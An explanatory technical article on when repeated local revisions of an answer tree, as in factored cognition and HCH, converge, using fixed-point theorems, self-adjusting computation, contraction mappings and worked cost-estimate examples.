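# When repeated local revisions of an answer tree converge to a consistent result

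## What is an answer tree, and when is it consistent?

An answer tree splits a hard question into smaller questions, and those into smaller ones, with a current answer to each. The main question is at the root, and each node below it holds a sub-question. Every node has an overseer, a person or a language model that writes the node's answer and sees only that node and its neighbours (the question directly above it and the sub-questions directly below). When one answer changes, the overseers of neighbouring nodes may revise theirs, which may lead to further revisions. The problem is to determine whether the revisions ever stop, and whether the answers are any good when they do. It comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the relevant mathematics is older and comes from other fields, such as numerical analysis and distributed computing.

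### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition is the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex thinking into small pieces that each make sense alone. Ought, the non-profit organisation that introduced the term, described its approach in a talk in May 2018. Each worker gets a workspace containing a question, a scratchpad for notes and a space for the reply. The worker has a short time, such as 15 minutes, to reply, write notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker, who knows only what the question conveys. These limits are meant to keep any worker from building up a private understanding of the problem, so that all the reasoning has to pass through written questions and answers, and a machine-learning system can learn to imitate the steps. Ought chose this approach for safety, because a bad outcome from such a system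 would have to come through a sequence of steps that humans had endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than training on results alone.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* (undated) illustrates the scheme with a multiplication, 351 × 5019. The top worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, it asks for the sum of these two numbers and 5019, and returns the answer, 1,761,669. Recent systems built on language models have a similar structure. The prompts in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) instruct a model to lay out a problem as a graph of self-contained nodes, each with a question and a list of the nodes whose results it needs. Sub-models then answer the questions without seeing the whole problem.

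With no limit on its size, the tree is a thought experiment. Paul Christiano, whose work on amplification Ought was reviewing, described it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first appeared in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The whole process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Whether it achieves anything depends on Hugh. The commenter Vaniver noted under the post that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies goes on forever and no question gets answered, but if he answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler parts, answers come back up the chain.

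The definition is circular. Amp(M) stands for a human who answers questions with the help of a model M, and imitative amplification, a proposed training method, trains M to imitate Amp(M). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) identifies HCH as the limit of that training, the fixed point at which M = Amp(M). The equation does not guarantee a single solution, and paulfchristiano acknowledges in a comment that there is a whole class of solutions when the chains of sub-questions never end. Nobody can build HCH, because it would need endless copies of Hugh. An answer tree is finite, but it can contain the same kind of circularity.

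### Workspaces that stay open

In plain recursion, each worker replies once, and that reply is final. According to Ought's taxonomy, the overall answer is wrong if the top worker makes a mistake, and a wrong reply lower down can spread upwards if the workers who use it are not careful. Workers can delegate nearly everything, but they still have to delegate well. If a worker chooses a bad decomposition or doesn't convey how far a result can be trusted, nobody later repairs the damage.

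Ought's remedy has two parts, edits and persistence. Edits let workers overwrite and delete a workspace's contents instead of only adding to them, so that each worker is responsible for one small change. Persistence means that a workspace stays open after it has produced a reply. The system can then go on presenting every workspace to new workers indefinitely, and each worker either makes a small improvement or passes. A tree can start from almost nothing, as in Ought's example, where the first reply to the question of how many cars there are in the United States is "I don't know".

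When a worker changes a reply, the system passes the new reply up to the parent workspace and marks the parent stale, meaning that it needs another look. When a worker rewords a sub-question, the system passes the new wording down to the child workspace and marks the child stale. Rewording makes sense only with persistence, because in plain recursion a different question opens a different workspace. Ought also suggests, more tentatively, marking a workspace stale when its budget (the amount of work it may use) increases.

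Suppose the worker on 300 × 5019 in the multiplication tree had mistakenly written 1,505,000. The addition question would then have contained the wrong number, and the root's reply would have been 1,760,969. Later, another worker visits the faulty workspace and corrects the number to 1,505,700, which makes the root stale. The root's next worker puts the right number into the addition question. This makes the addition workspace stale, and a worker there replies 1,761,669. The root is now stale again, and a last worker copies the new sum into the root's reply. These four edits repair the tree, and none of the four workers needed to understand more than one workspace.

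Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* describes a best guess at a practical system. The first stage includes edits and persistence, as well as recursion and pointers (short labels that stand in for data too large to display). Edits and persistence are included from the start because the paper's author had found recursive question-answering hard without persistence and wanted to reduce each worker's responsibility.

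Plain recursion always has exactly one workspace waiting for action, but in a persistent tree every workspace is open at once. An algorithm must choose which one to work on next, because a worker sees only one of them. Ought expects this choice to matter a good deal for efficiency. But if the aim is eventual convergence to high-quality responses, it may be good enough, according to the taxonomy, to "repeatedly loop over all workspaces".

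This is a hedged conjecture. Ought gives no argument for it and names no conditions under which it would hold. It also combines two claims, that looping makes the tree stop changing and that the resulting tree is a good one. The Ought talk instead leaves open whether a greatly scaled-up system would behave chaotically, with results that depend strongly on the starting conditions, or whether there is a basin of attraction towards which all careful ways of setting up the system would converge.

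### A formal model

Testing the conjecture requires a more exact description than the taxonomy provides. The model below, which is not Ought's own, translates Ought's scheme into the ordinary mathematical language of iteration.

Number the nodes from 1 to n, and let xᵢ be the current answer at node i. The list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the state of the tree. An answer may be a number, a yes or no, a probability or a page of text, and it includes the wording of any sub-questions the node puts to its children, since the children see that wording. Let fᵢ(x) be what the overseer of node i would write, given what is on display there. The revision map F collects these responses:

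F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x)).

A local revision replaces a single xᵢ with fᵢ(x) and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. A state x is consistent if F(x) = x, meaning it is a fixed point of F. In Ought's terms, every worker would pass in such a state.

Writing fᵢ as a function of the present state assumes that the past affects the next revision only through what remains on the page. The Ought talk makes this assumption explicitly, treating the human policy as a stateless map from what a worker sees to what the worker does. Edits also hide the past, because after an overwrite the next worker sees only the latest version. This simplifies the analysis, but Ought's taxonomy lists it as a possible drawback, since one person who had worked through all the revisions might act differently from a series of newcomers.

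Finally, the schedule specifies the order in which overseers act and how outdated the answers each one sees are. When we loop over all workspaces, the overseers take turns and always see the latest answers. They might also all act at once, or act on old information, and the outcome can depend on the schedule.

The tree reaches a consistent state, F(x) = x, when the last stale marker disappears, provided that every node starts out stale, overseers see current answers, and each response depends only on the neighbours. Under these conditions, any unmarked node holds exactly what its overseer would write now, because nothing the overseer sees there has changed since the last revision. The argument fails if an overseer can improve an answer when no neighbour has changed, and Ought's design encourages workers to do this. An unmarked workspace may then contain an arithmetical slip. Looping over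 all the workspaces will eventually bring someone to it, but visiting only the stale ones may not.

The downward markers can also create circular dependencies. Reworded sub-questions carry information down the tree, so a child's answer can depend on its parent's answer, which depends on the child's. If replies were the only information passed, and they only travelled upwards, the answers at the bottom would determine their parents' answers, and so on to the root. The multiplication tree passes information down without creating a circle, because the wording of the addition depends on the two products and neither product depends on the sum.

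### A project whose cost depends on its size

A cost estimate can contain a real circle. The question at the root is what a project will cost in total, R, and the two sub-questions ask for the cost of labour, L, and of materials, M. The overseer at the root adds the two. The other overseers each start from a base figure and add a share of the total, because a bigger project needs more supervision and wastes more material:

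R = L + M, L = 10 + 0.2R, M = 20 + 0.1R.

Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Whenever the total changes, the root's overseer puts the new figure into both sub-questions, which makes both children stale. The revision map is F(R, L, M) = (L + M, 10 + 0.2R, 20 + 0.1R). The total starts at zero, and in each round the labour and materials overseers revise before the root does.

| Round | Labour | Materials | Total | Distance from 42.86 |
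|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12.86 |
| 2 | 16 | 23 | 39 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 23.9 | 41.7 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 18.34 | 24.17 | 42.51 | 0.35 |

One round changes a total of R to 30 + 0.3R. The total stays the same only when R = 30 + 0.3R, which gives R = 30/0.7, or about 42.86, with labour at 18.57 and materials at 24.29. Each round multiplies the distance from this fixed total by 0.3.

### Stopping, agreement, uniqueness and truth

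Someone who says that a tree has converged may mean any of four things, and the cost example separates them.

The weakest sense of consistency is that the process has stopped. With exact arithmetic, the revisions to the cost tree never stop, because the total keeps getting closer to 42.86 without reaching it. The process can also stop too early. If the money for overseers runs out after round 2, the page shows labour of 16, materials of 23 and a total of 39. The figures add up, so a reader would notice nothing wrong, but the labour overseer would now write 17.8 if shown the total of 39.

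Agreement in the sense of F(x) = x rules that out, since it requires that no overseer, even at the bottom, would change an answer. It is still a local property. Bottman and Richardson (2026) use the word consistency differently in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*. They define a tree of questions and merge some of its steps into single, larger questions. They call a model consistent if it reaches the same final answer however much of the tree is merged. Their example asks who was First Lady when World War 2 ended, in three steps that find the date, the president and the president's wife. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, answered Bess Truman for three of the four versions of the tree, but Eleanor Roosevelt when asked the whole question at once. Its three step-by-step answers fit together, so no overseer would have cause to change one. The tree is therefore consistent in the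 F(x) = x sense, although the model is inconsistent on it by Bottman and Richardson's definition.

A tree can also have more than one consistent state. The cost tree has only one in exact arithmetic, but it has at least two if the overseers round to whole thousands. From a starting total of 0, the totals run 30, 39, 42 and stay there, with labour at 18 and materials at 24. From a starting total of 100, they fall to 43 and stay there, with labour at 19. The tree and overseers are the same in both cases, so which state is reached depends only on the starting total. For HCH, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in theory there should be a single fixed point if every sub-question is a strict reduction of the original, but that in practice several could be possible.

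Answers are true if they match the world, but F includes only the facts the overseers know. If the price of steel has doubled and the materials overseer has not heard, the tree still settles at 42.86. Agreement can still be evidence of truth, though. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) asked twelve language models two-step questions, once directly and once step by step, and scored how well the two final answers matched. Models whose answers matched more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on four sets of questions.

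On individual questions, agreement and correctness don't always go together. Asked which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is, one model answered "Coastal mountains" by both routes, while the answer key gave "the Coast Range". Bottman and colleagues conclude that agreement is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of a correct answer, but their own examples suggest that it isn't necessary either. On a question about the birthplace of Eutychides, the direct answer, Greek mythology, was right, although the step-by-step route turned to geography and gave Corinthia.

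Ought had a related worry that in a large tree, every worker might act sensibly on the information they have, while a failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole tree.

### Real answers and real overseers

So far F has been a function, so the same display always produces the same answer, and it has always been clear whether two answers are the same. This is an idealisation, because real overseers vary and real answers are text.

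For text, it is not obvious what "unchanged" means. In a small check reported in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 received the same prompt twice. Both final answers were correct and had the same value, but the derivations differed token by token (a token is a word or part of one). If every change of wording marked the neighbours stale, a tree with such overseers might never stop being revised, even though the substance of its answers stayed the same. The natural fix is to define in advance which answers count as equal, and to require only that F(x) equal x in that sense. Bottman and colleagues do this for a set of mostly numerical questions, where "two", "2" and "2 months" count as one answer. For other questions they measure the overlap of words, so the rule partly determines which answers count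 as correct. For example, "Coastal mountains" counted as wrong because it shared too few words with "the Coast Range".

Language models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always pick the most likely next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the servers, which process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. An overseer's output therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation in two older, small models. When the same prompt was repeated exactly at temperature zero, the share of distinct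 outputs was about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new text. These figures count any change in wording, so they probably overstate how often the substance changed.

People's answers vary more, and in substance. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced software professionals estimate sixty tasks over three months, with six of the tasks repeated unannounced. When the same person estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate exceeded the lower by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. One participant estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30. If a labour estimate of 18.57 moved by the median amount, it would become about 27.9 or 12.4, a far larger change than the 0.35 that separates the cost tree from its resting point after four rounds.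 Seven people are a small sample, and they could not look back at their earlier figures, whereas an overseer in a persistent workspace sees the old answer and may pass without revising it. Adding the estimates for the six tasks together also reduced the inconsistency somewhat, from 50% to 36%.

The Ought talk deals with variation between people by pretending that all humans are essentially identical, "which is obviously false", as the speaker immediately says. It also proposes storing each response and reusing it whenever the same display comes up again. This makes the overseers' response a function of the display, but it keeps whichever response came first, good or bad. Another way is to let F stand for the overseers' average response and treat the rest as noise. In the cost tree, if the noise adds an independent error to each round's total, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the total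 eventually fluctuates around 42.86 with a standard deviation of s/√(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.05s. Nearly all of the remaining scatter therefore comes from the latest round of answers.

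## Does revision always settle when answers depend only on the answers below them?

Yes, revision always settles if each overseer gives the same answer whenever it sees the same display and the schedule keeps returning to every node. The tree then reaches the same final state from any starting point and in any order of revision. The order affects how much work this takes, sometimes enormously.

### The proof from the leaves up

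We draw an arrow from node j to node i whenever the answer at i depends on the answer at j. If the arrows form no cycle, every node has a level. A node that depends on nothing has level 0, and any other node is one level above the highest node it depends on.

An overseer at level 0 reads no other answers, so it writes the same answer at every visit, and that answer is final after the first visit. Suppose that all answers up to level k are final. An overseer at level k + 1 reads only those answers, so its display no longer changes. At its next visit it writes the answer that goes with that display, and it repeats that answer at every later visit. The schedule keeps returning to every node, so each level becomes final in turn, up to the root.

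The final state is consistent, because no overseer would change anything. It is the only consistent state, because every consistent state must have the same answers at level 0, hence the same at level 1, and so on. A fresh computation from the bottom up gives the same result, since it is one of the possible schedules. The starting answers don't affect the result, and the proof still works if overseers act simultaneously or see old answers, as long as newer answers eventually replace the ones they see.

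This is a published theorem for networks in which each node has finitely many possible values. *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (2013) credits it to Robert, who proved in 1980 that a network without cycles has exactly one fixed point. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (Richard, 2009) gives the version closest to an answer tree, also due to Robert, in which nodes change one at a time and the schedule visits each node infinitely often. The proof above doesn't assume finitely many values, so it also applies to answers that are real numbers or pages of text. When all n nodes revise at once, they settle in at most n rounds, according to *Period Piece* (2026). The proof by levels lowers this bound to the number of levels.

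The multiplication tree fits the theorem only if we count questions and replies as separate entries, because the root and the addition workspace depend on each other. The entries form four levels: the two products, the wording of the addition question, the sum, and the root's reply. If the workspaces are already open, every reply starts as "I don't know", and all the workers act at once in each round, then each round settles one level. The root's reply becomes 1,761,669 in the fourth round.

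Persistent workspaces can also break the theorem's conditions. When a worker sees the old reply and improves on it, the new answer depends on the old one, which is a cycle of length one. If workers keep changing "about" to "roughly" and back, the node never settles, even if the rest of the tree has no cycles.

A rule for which answers count as equal helps here. The system in *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) reruns a step and passes the change on only if the new output differs from the old one by a stated criterion. The proof still works with such a rule if equivalent displays always produce equivalent answers. An overseer whose estimate changes when "2 months" becomes "two months" violates this condition.

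### Self-adjusting computation

Ought's taxonomy suggests that persistent workspaces and a way to take in new observations "might recover a version of self-adjusting computation". Self-adjusting computation updates a program's output when its input changes, without rerunning the whole program. The first run records which steps read which values. When a value changes, the system reruns the steps that read it, then the steps that read their results, and so on. This process is called change propagation, and Ought's stale markers serve much the same purpose.

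Acar, Blume and Donham (2011) prove two theorems in *A Consistent Semantics of Self-Adjusting Computation*. Their consistency theorem states that any two evaluations of the same program, starting from the same stored data, yield the same result. Their correctness theorem states that this result matches that of an ordinary run with no reuse and no overwriting. Their model allows any pattern of reuse, including reuse of a run on different data, which change propagation then updates. They require that the stored data the program can reach contain no cycles. They checked the proofs by computer after failing to write one on paper.

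The guarantee also needs repeatable steps. *Efficient Parallel Self-Adjusting Computation* (Anderson, Blelloch and colleagues, 2021) requires every program to produce exactly the same output when rerun on the same input, so a program that uses random numbers must generate them beforehand and keep them. Storing an overseer's responses for reuse, as Ought proposes, has a similar effect.

Changes to the dependencies themselves create another difficulty. Suppose steps A and B both need to run again, and B originally came after A. If B runs first, it may miss a value that A is about to write, and Anderson and colleagues point out that the recorded dependencies may not show that B will need it. The same can happen in an answer tree when an overseer chooses a new decomposition, which adds dependencies. A schedule that keeps returning to every node would correct B later, but change propagation makes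 only one pass, so it has to follow the program's original order.

Developers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) says that without a record of dependencies, teams tend either to reuse outdated outputs or to pay to rerun everything. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, built dependency graphs from records of what AI agents had read, and used them to choose which decisions to repair after a fact changed. On 60 new workflows, each run twice, gpt-6.1-sol got every plan right with either an improved version of the graph or the full context, and using the graph lowered the estimated total cost by 4.0%. With gpt-6-luna, 84.8% of plans were right using the graph, compared with 99.6% using the full context. Such graphs can omit alternatives that the agent never visited. In an answer tree, a missing arrow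 means that a node does not become stale when it should. Looping over all workspaces avoids that error but costs more.

### A chain of diamonds

Jane Street, a trading firm, built a library for self-adjusting computation and found that revising in a careless order can cause severe problems. *Seven Implementations of Incremental*, a talk on the library's history, uses a diamond to explain the problem. In a diamond, one node feeds two others, and both feed a fourth. This can happen in an answer tree when a parent uses one reply in the wording of two further sub-questions and then combines their answers.

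Several diamonds can be stacked so that the last node of each is the first node of the next. In each diamond, the two middle nodes copy the number they receive, and the last node adds the copies. All the numbers start at 0, and then the source changes to 1. A depth-first algorithm follows each change as far as it goes before turning to the next one. The left copy becomes 1, the sum becomes 1, and the algorithm revises every node further along. The right copy then becomes 1, which raises the sum to 2, and the algorithm revises all those nodes again. The second diamond's sum therefore passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the third diamond's through every whole number up to 8. Depth-first order needs 2^(m+2) − 4 revisions for m diamonds. Bottom-up order needs only 3m, because it revises each node once, after everything the node reads is final.

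| Diamonds | Depth-first revisions | Bottom-up revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 28 | 9 |
| 10 | 4,092 | 30 |

Ought's proposal to loop over all the workspaces does better here than depth-first order. Even if each loop runs in the worst direction, from the root down, the change advances one level per loop. Ten diamonds have 20 levels above the source, so 20 loops over 30 nodes, or 600 visits, are enough. In 570 of those visits, the overseer has nothing to change.

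Jane Street first avoided the repetition by making two passes. The first marks everything that might need to change and counts each node's outdated inputs, and the second recomputes a node only when its count reaches zero. This makes it hard to stop early. If a node holds the larger of two numbers and the smaller one changes but stays smaller, the nodes that depend on it don't need recomputing, but the first pass has already marked them. A later version kept a queue and took the node that came earliest in dependency order, so it could stop wherever an answer stayed the same. That version was one and a half to four times slower than the original. The overhead would matter much less in an answer tree, where each revision may take a person 15 minutes.

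### Questions that get smaller

So far the tree has been finite, with every chain of questions ending at a leaf. In HCH, Hugh decides what to ask, and the definition doesn't require the chain of questions to end. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could ever finish. If the real Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same. Kennaway proposed that Hugh ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than the one he is answering, in some well-ordered sense.

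A set of questions is well-founded if it contains no infinite chain of ever smaller questions. Suppose Hugh follows Kennaway's rule and two different machines both satisfy the definition of HCH. Because the questions are well-founded, we can pick one that the machines answer differently even though they answer all smaller questions the same way. Hugh gets the same replies from both machines, so he gives the same answer with each, which is a contradiction. HCH is therefore unique, for the same reason that an acyclic tree has only one final state.

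Without the rule, more than one answer can satisfy the definition. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, the definition requires only that the machine's answer equal itself, so any answer satisfies it. Christiano would not rely on a method to find the good solution by itself in such cases.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives an example in which the questions do get smaller. Hugh receives a description of a computer partway through a calculation. If the calculation has finished, he reports the result. Otherwise, he carries out one step and asks the machine about the resulting description. Each question is one step closer to the end, though Hugh may not know how many steps remain. The post proves by induction on the remaining steps that the answers are correct, and concludes that HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only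 polynomially with the length of the question. This partly answers another of Kennaway's worries, that Hugh would merely get the answer he could have reached alone, but faster, because the calculation may take far longer than the limited time Hugh has in the proof.

With pointers, the same method works for any calculation that eventually stops. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a calculation will stop. There is therefore no general test for whether a method of splitting questions is well-founded, so imposing a limit from outside is safer.

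Ought's taxonomy does this with budgets. Each workspace has a budget of calls to workers, and a worker who asks a sub-question specifies how much of that budget the sub-question may use. Suppose each visit uses at least one call, so that a sub-question always gets less than its parent had. Then even a worker who passes a question on in the same words is asking a smaller question, because the budget is part of the question. When the budget runs out, the worker has to answer alone, perhaps with "I don't know".

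A depth limit works in the same way. The commenter cousin_it proposed ten levels, with one day of thinking and ten queries for each person. If every query goes to a new person, the total is 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it doubted it, arguing that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

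Limiting the tree's depth makes the answer unique, but a different limit may give a different answer. For example, if Hugh always contradicts the machine's answer, each added level reverses the result, so it never settles however deep the tree gets.

Budgets are harder to define when workspaces persist. Ought tentatively suggests giving a sub-question a small budget, increasing it later, and returning any unused budget to the parent. If the parent increases the budget because of the child's reply, the parent and child depend on each other again. A fixed total budget would still end the process, but perhaps before the answers agree.

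### Where cycles come from

Parents create cycles when they reword a question in response to its answer. Suppose a parent asks what a crew of five would cost, and the child replies with a price and a warning that five people would miss the deadline. The parent changes the question to ask about a crew of six, the child replies that six would exceed the budget, and the parent goes back to asking about five.

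A child can also read the parent's current answer, as in the cost tree. Ought's taxonomy includes a command, "reflect", that could show a worker the workspaces above it, for instance to learn which unit the parent would prefer. The dependency becomes circular if the worker reads an answer that depends on its own reply, but not if it reads only the parent's original question. Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes a stronger form of HCH in which the simulated people also talk to each other directly and share a memory. Any two people who read and write the same notes can then depend on each other.

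Shared nodes are a third source. In the discussion of HCH, Vaniver noted that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Storing the lemma once avoids the repeated work, but if A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, it also turns an endless chain of copies into a loop of three nodes. Vaniver suggested passing down the list of questions already asked, so that Hugh could notice the repetition. At Jane Street, programmers who reused parts of earlier computations often created links that ran against the established order. Early versions of the library then went into an infinite loop or raised an error. A later version worked out a new order, which helps only if the links do not form a true cycle.

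Software can also end the process by skipping cycles. The system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which revises the memory of AI agents, sets no limit on how far a change may spread. It removes duplicates from its queue, skips cycles that lead back to the entries where the change began, and stops when the queue is empty. This guarantees that revision ends, but in an answer tree a skipped node might still hold an answer that its overseer would now change.

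We can also apply Robert's theorem to a tree with cycles. If we hold fixed the answers at k nodes whose removal would break every cycle, the rest of the tree settles in exactly one way. So if each node has q possible answers, the tree has at most q^k consistent states, a form of what *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices* (2023) calls the feedback bound. In the cost tree, removing the root breaks every cycle, so fixing the total determines labour and materials. The result is consistent exactly when they add up to that total.

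## When do overseers who respond to one another converge?

Overseers who respond to one another converge if every change shrinks by a fixed proportion as it travels around the tree. In the cost tree, where the children revised before the root, the error in the total shrank to 0.3 of its previous size each round. The mathematics of contractions makes this condition precise and extends it to trees with many loops.

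Suppose for now that every answer is a number and that all the overseers revise at once, although real overseers would revise at less regular times. Each then sees the answers from the previous round. Starting from zero, the total in the cost tree runs 0, 30, 30, 39, 39, 41.7. The root needs one round to pass a new total down and another to collect the replies, so the error now takes two rounds to shrink by the same factor.

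### Banach's theorem

We first need a distance between two states of the tree. One choice is the maximum norm, which takes the largest difference between corresponding answers. With d for the distance, the revision map F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) for all states x and y.

Banach's theorem states that a contraction F has exactly one fixed point, and that applying F repeatedly leads to it from every starting state. Mooij and Kappen state the theorem in this form in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm* and leave its short proof to textbooks.

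Let x(k) be the state after k rounds, and let D be the distance between x(0) and x(1). Each round multiplies the distance between successive states by at most c, so x(k) and x(k + 1) are at most cᵏD apart. The distance from x(k) to any later state is therefore at most

cᵏD + cᵏ⁺¹D + cᵏ⁺²D + … = cᵏD/(1 − c).

This goes to zero as k grows, so the states close in on a single state x\*. (The theorem requires a complete space, meaning that any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Lists of real numbers form such a space.) The distance between F(x\*) and x(k + 1) is at most c times the distance between x\* and x(k), which also goes to zero. The states therefore approach both F(x\*) and x\*, so the two must be equal. If y\* is also a fixed point, then d(x\*, y\*) = d(F(x\*), F(y\*)) ≤ c · d(x\*, y\*), which is possible only if the distance is zero, so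 y\* = x\*. By the same inequality, the distance from x\* after k rounds is at most cᵏ times the initial distance.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a consistent state exists, that there is only one, and that revision reaches it. It requires the fixed factor c, and it isn't enough that revision moves any two states closer together. Suppose an overseer who sees an estimate x of at least 1 replaces it with x + 1/x. This brings any two different estimates closer together, but the factor by which the gap shrinks approaches 1 as the estimates grow. Starting from 1, the estimates are 1, 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and so on, rising forever, and no consistent state exists.

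### The influence matrix

To find c for a particular tree, we can ask how strongly each answer depends on each of the others. The influence matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and its entry in row i and column j says how far answer i moves when answer j moves by one unit. We could measure an entry by showing an overseer two displays that differ in a single answer and comparing the responses. For the cost tree the matrix is

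| | Total | Labour | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Labour** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Materials** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The overseers here are linear, meaning that F(x) = Ax + b for a fixed list b of base figures. If e is the list of errors, that is, the differences between the current answers and a consistent state, then the errors are Ae after one round and A²e after two, because the base figures cancel. The errors die away from every starting point if the powers of A shrink to zero, which depends on the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors that keeps its proportions from round to round, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the pattern grows or shrinks. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Every pattern of errors dies away if and only if ρ is below 1.

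In the cost tree the eigenvalues are 0, √0.3 and −√0.3, so ρ = √0.3, or about 0.55. Two rounds multiply the error by 0.3, which matches the totals above.

Yet Banach's theorem seems not to apply here, because it requires a contraction factor below 1. In the maximum norm, as Mooij and Kappen recall, a matrix's contraction factor is its largest row sum, ignoring minus signs. The root's row sums to 2, because if labour and materials are both 1 too high, the total is 2 too high. If we instead add up the sizes of the errors at all the nodes, the factor is the largest column sum, which is exactly 1 and therefore still too large.

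The remedy is to measure errors in a different unit at each node, so that an error of 0.4 in labour or 0.2 in materials counts as much as an error of 1 in the total. If every error is at most one unit, the next total is wrong by at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The next labour figure is wrong by at most 0.2 and the next materials figure by at most 0.1, each half a unit. F is therefore a contraction in these units, with c = 0.6. The best units, roughly 0.37 for labour and 0.18 for materials, reduce c to about 0.55.

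No choice can give a smaller factor than that, because every such factor is at least ρ. Mooij and Kappen also point out that we can always choose a way of measuring distance that brings the factor as close to ρ as we like. For linear overseers, then, ρ below 1 is the exact condition for convergence from every start, and a row sum above 1 may show only that we chose the wrong units. We can also see this by taking two rounds at once. The rows of A² sum to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so the two rounds together are a contraction even in the plain maximum norm.

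Real overseers are seldom linear. A labour overseer might react strongly to a change in a small total and hardly at all to the same change in a large one. Mooij and Kappen prove a theorem that covers such cases in their work on belief propagation, a procedure in which nodes exchange summaries of evidence. Suppose a single matrix A bounds every influence, whatever the current state of the tree. If ρ(A) is below 1, revision converges to a single consistent state from any start. They assume a slightly narrower form for F, but their proof uses only the bounds. They consider several rounds together, as we just did. The combined influences after n rounds cannot exceed Aⁿ, and for some n that matrix is small enough to make n rounds a contraction.

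It is tempting to compute ρ separately at each state and to expect convergence if it is always below 1. Mooij and Kappen warn against this. They write that the shortcut is valid for two variables and fails for more, but a known counterexample needs only two. Let the overseers of x and y respond with

f₁(x, y) = −1.1y³/(1 + x² + y²) and f₂(x, y) = 1.1x³/(1 + x² + y²).

The local spectral radius is below 0.96 at every state, but answers that start at (√10, 0) never converge. They move to (0, √10), then (−√10, 0), then (0, −√10), then back to (√10, 0), and repeat this cycle forever. The local spectral radius is misleading here because each overseer is sensitive at a different point in the cycle. Each answer's influence on the other reaches 1.24 in some states, so a matrix that covered all states would have a spectral radius of at least 1.24, and the theorem would not guarantee convergence.

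### Running away and swinging

We can break the cost tree in two ways by changing how the overseers respond to the total. First let L = 10 + 0.7R and M = 20 + 0.5R, so that both overseers add much larger shares for supervision and waste. A round trip, in which both children revise and the root then adds up their figures, now turns a total of R into 30 + 1.2R. The gain, the factor by which a round trip multiplies an error, is therefore 1.2. Starting from 30, the total climbs to 66, then 109, then 161, and keeps growing without limit. The tree does have a consistent state, with labour at −95, materials at −55 and a total of −150, but no real project can have negative costs.

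In the second case, the overseers lower their figures when the total looks high and raise them when it looks low. With L = 40 − 0.9R and M = 30 − 0.6R, a round trip turns R into 70 − 1.5R. The consistent total is 28, with labour at 14.8 and materials at 13.2, and all three figures are sensible. But if the overseers start from a total of 30, the next total is 25 and the one after that is 32.5. Because the gain is −1.5, each estimate lands on the opposite side of 28 from the last and 1.5 times as far away.

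The second tree is much easier to repair than the first, even though its spectral radius ρ under simultaneous revision is worse, at about 1.22 compared with about 1.10.

The repair is damping, in which an overseer moves only part of the way from the old answer to the new one. Suppose the root moves a fraction θ of the way. If g is the original gain, the damped gain is

(1 − θ) + θg = 1 − θ(1 − g).

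Moving halfway turns a gain of −1.5 into −0.25, so the swings die out quickly. But a gain of 1.2 only falls to 1.1, so the process still diverges, though more slowly.

| Round trip | Gain 1.2 | Gain 1.2, halfway | Gain −1.5 | Gain −1.5, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 66 | 48 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 109.2 | 67.8 | 32.5 | 28.13 |
| 3 | 161.0 | 89.6 | 21.25 | 27.97 |
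| 4 | 223.2 | 113.5 | 38.13 | 28.01 |

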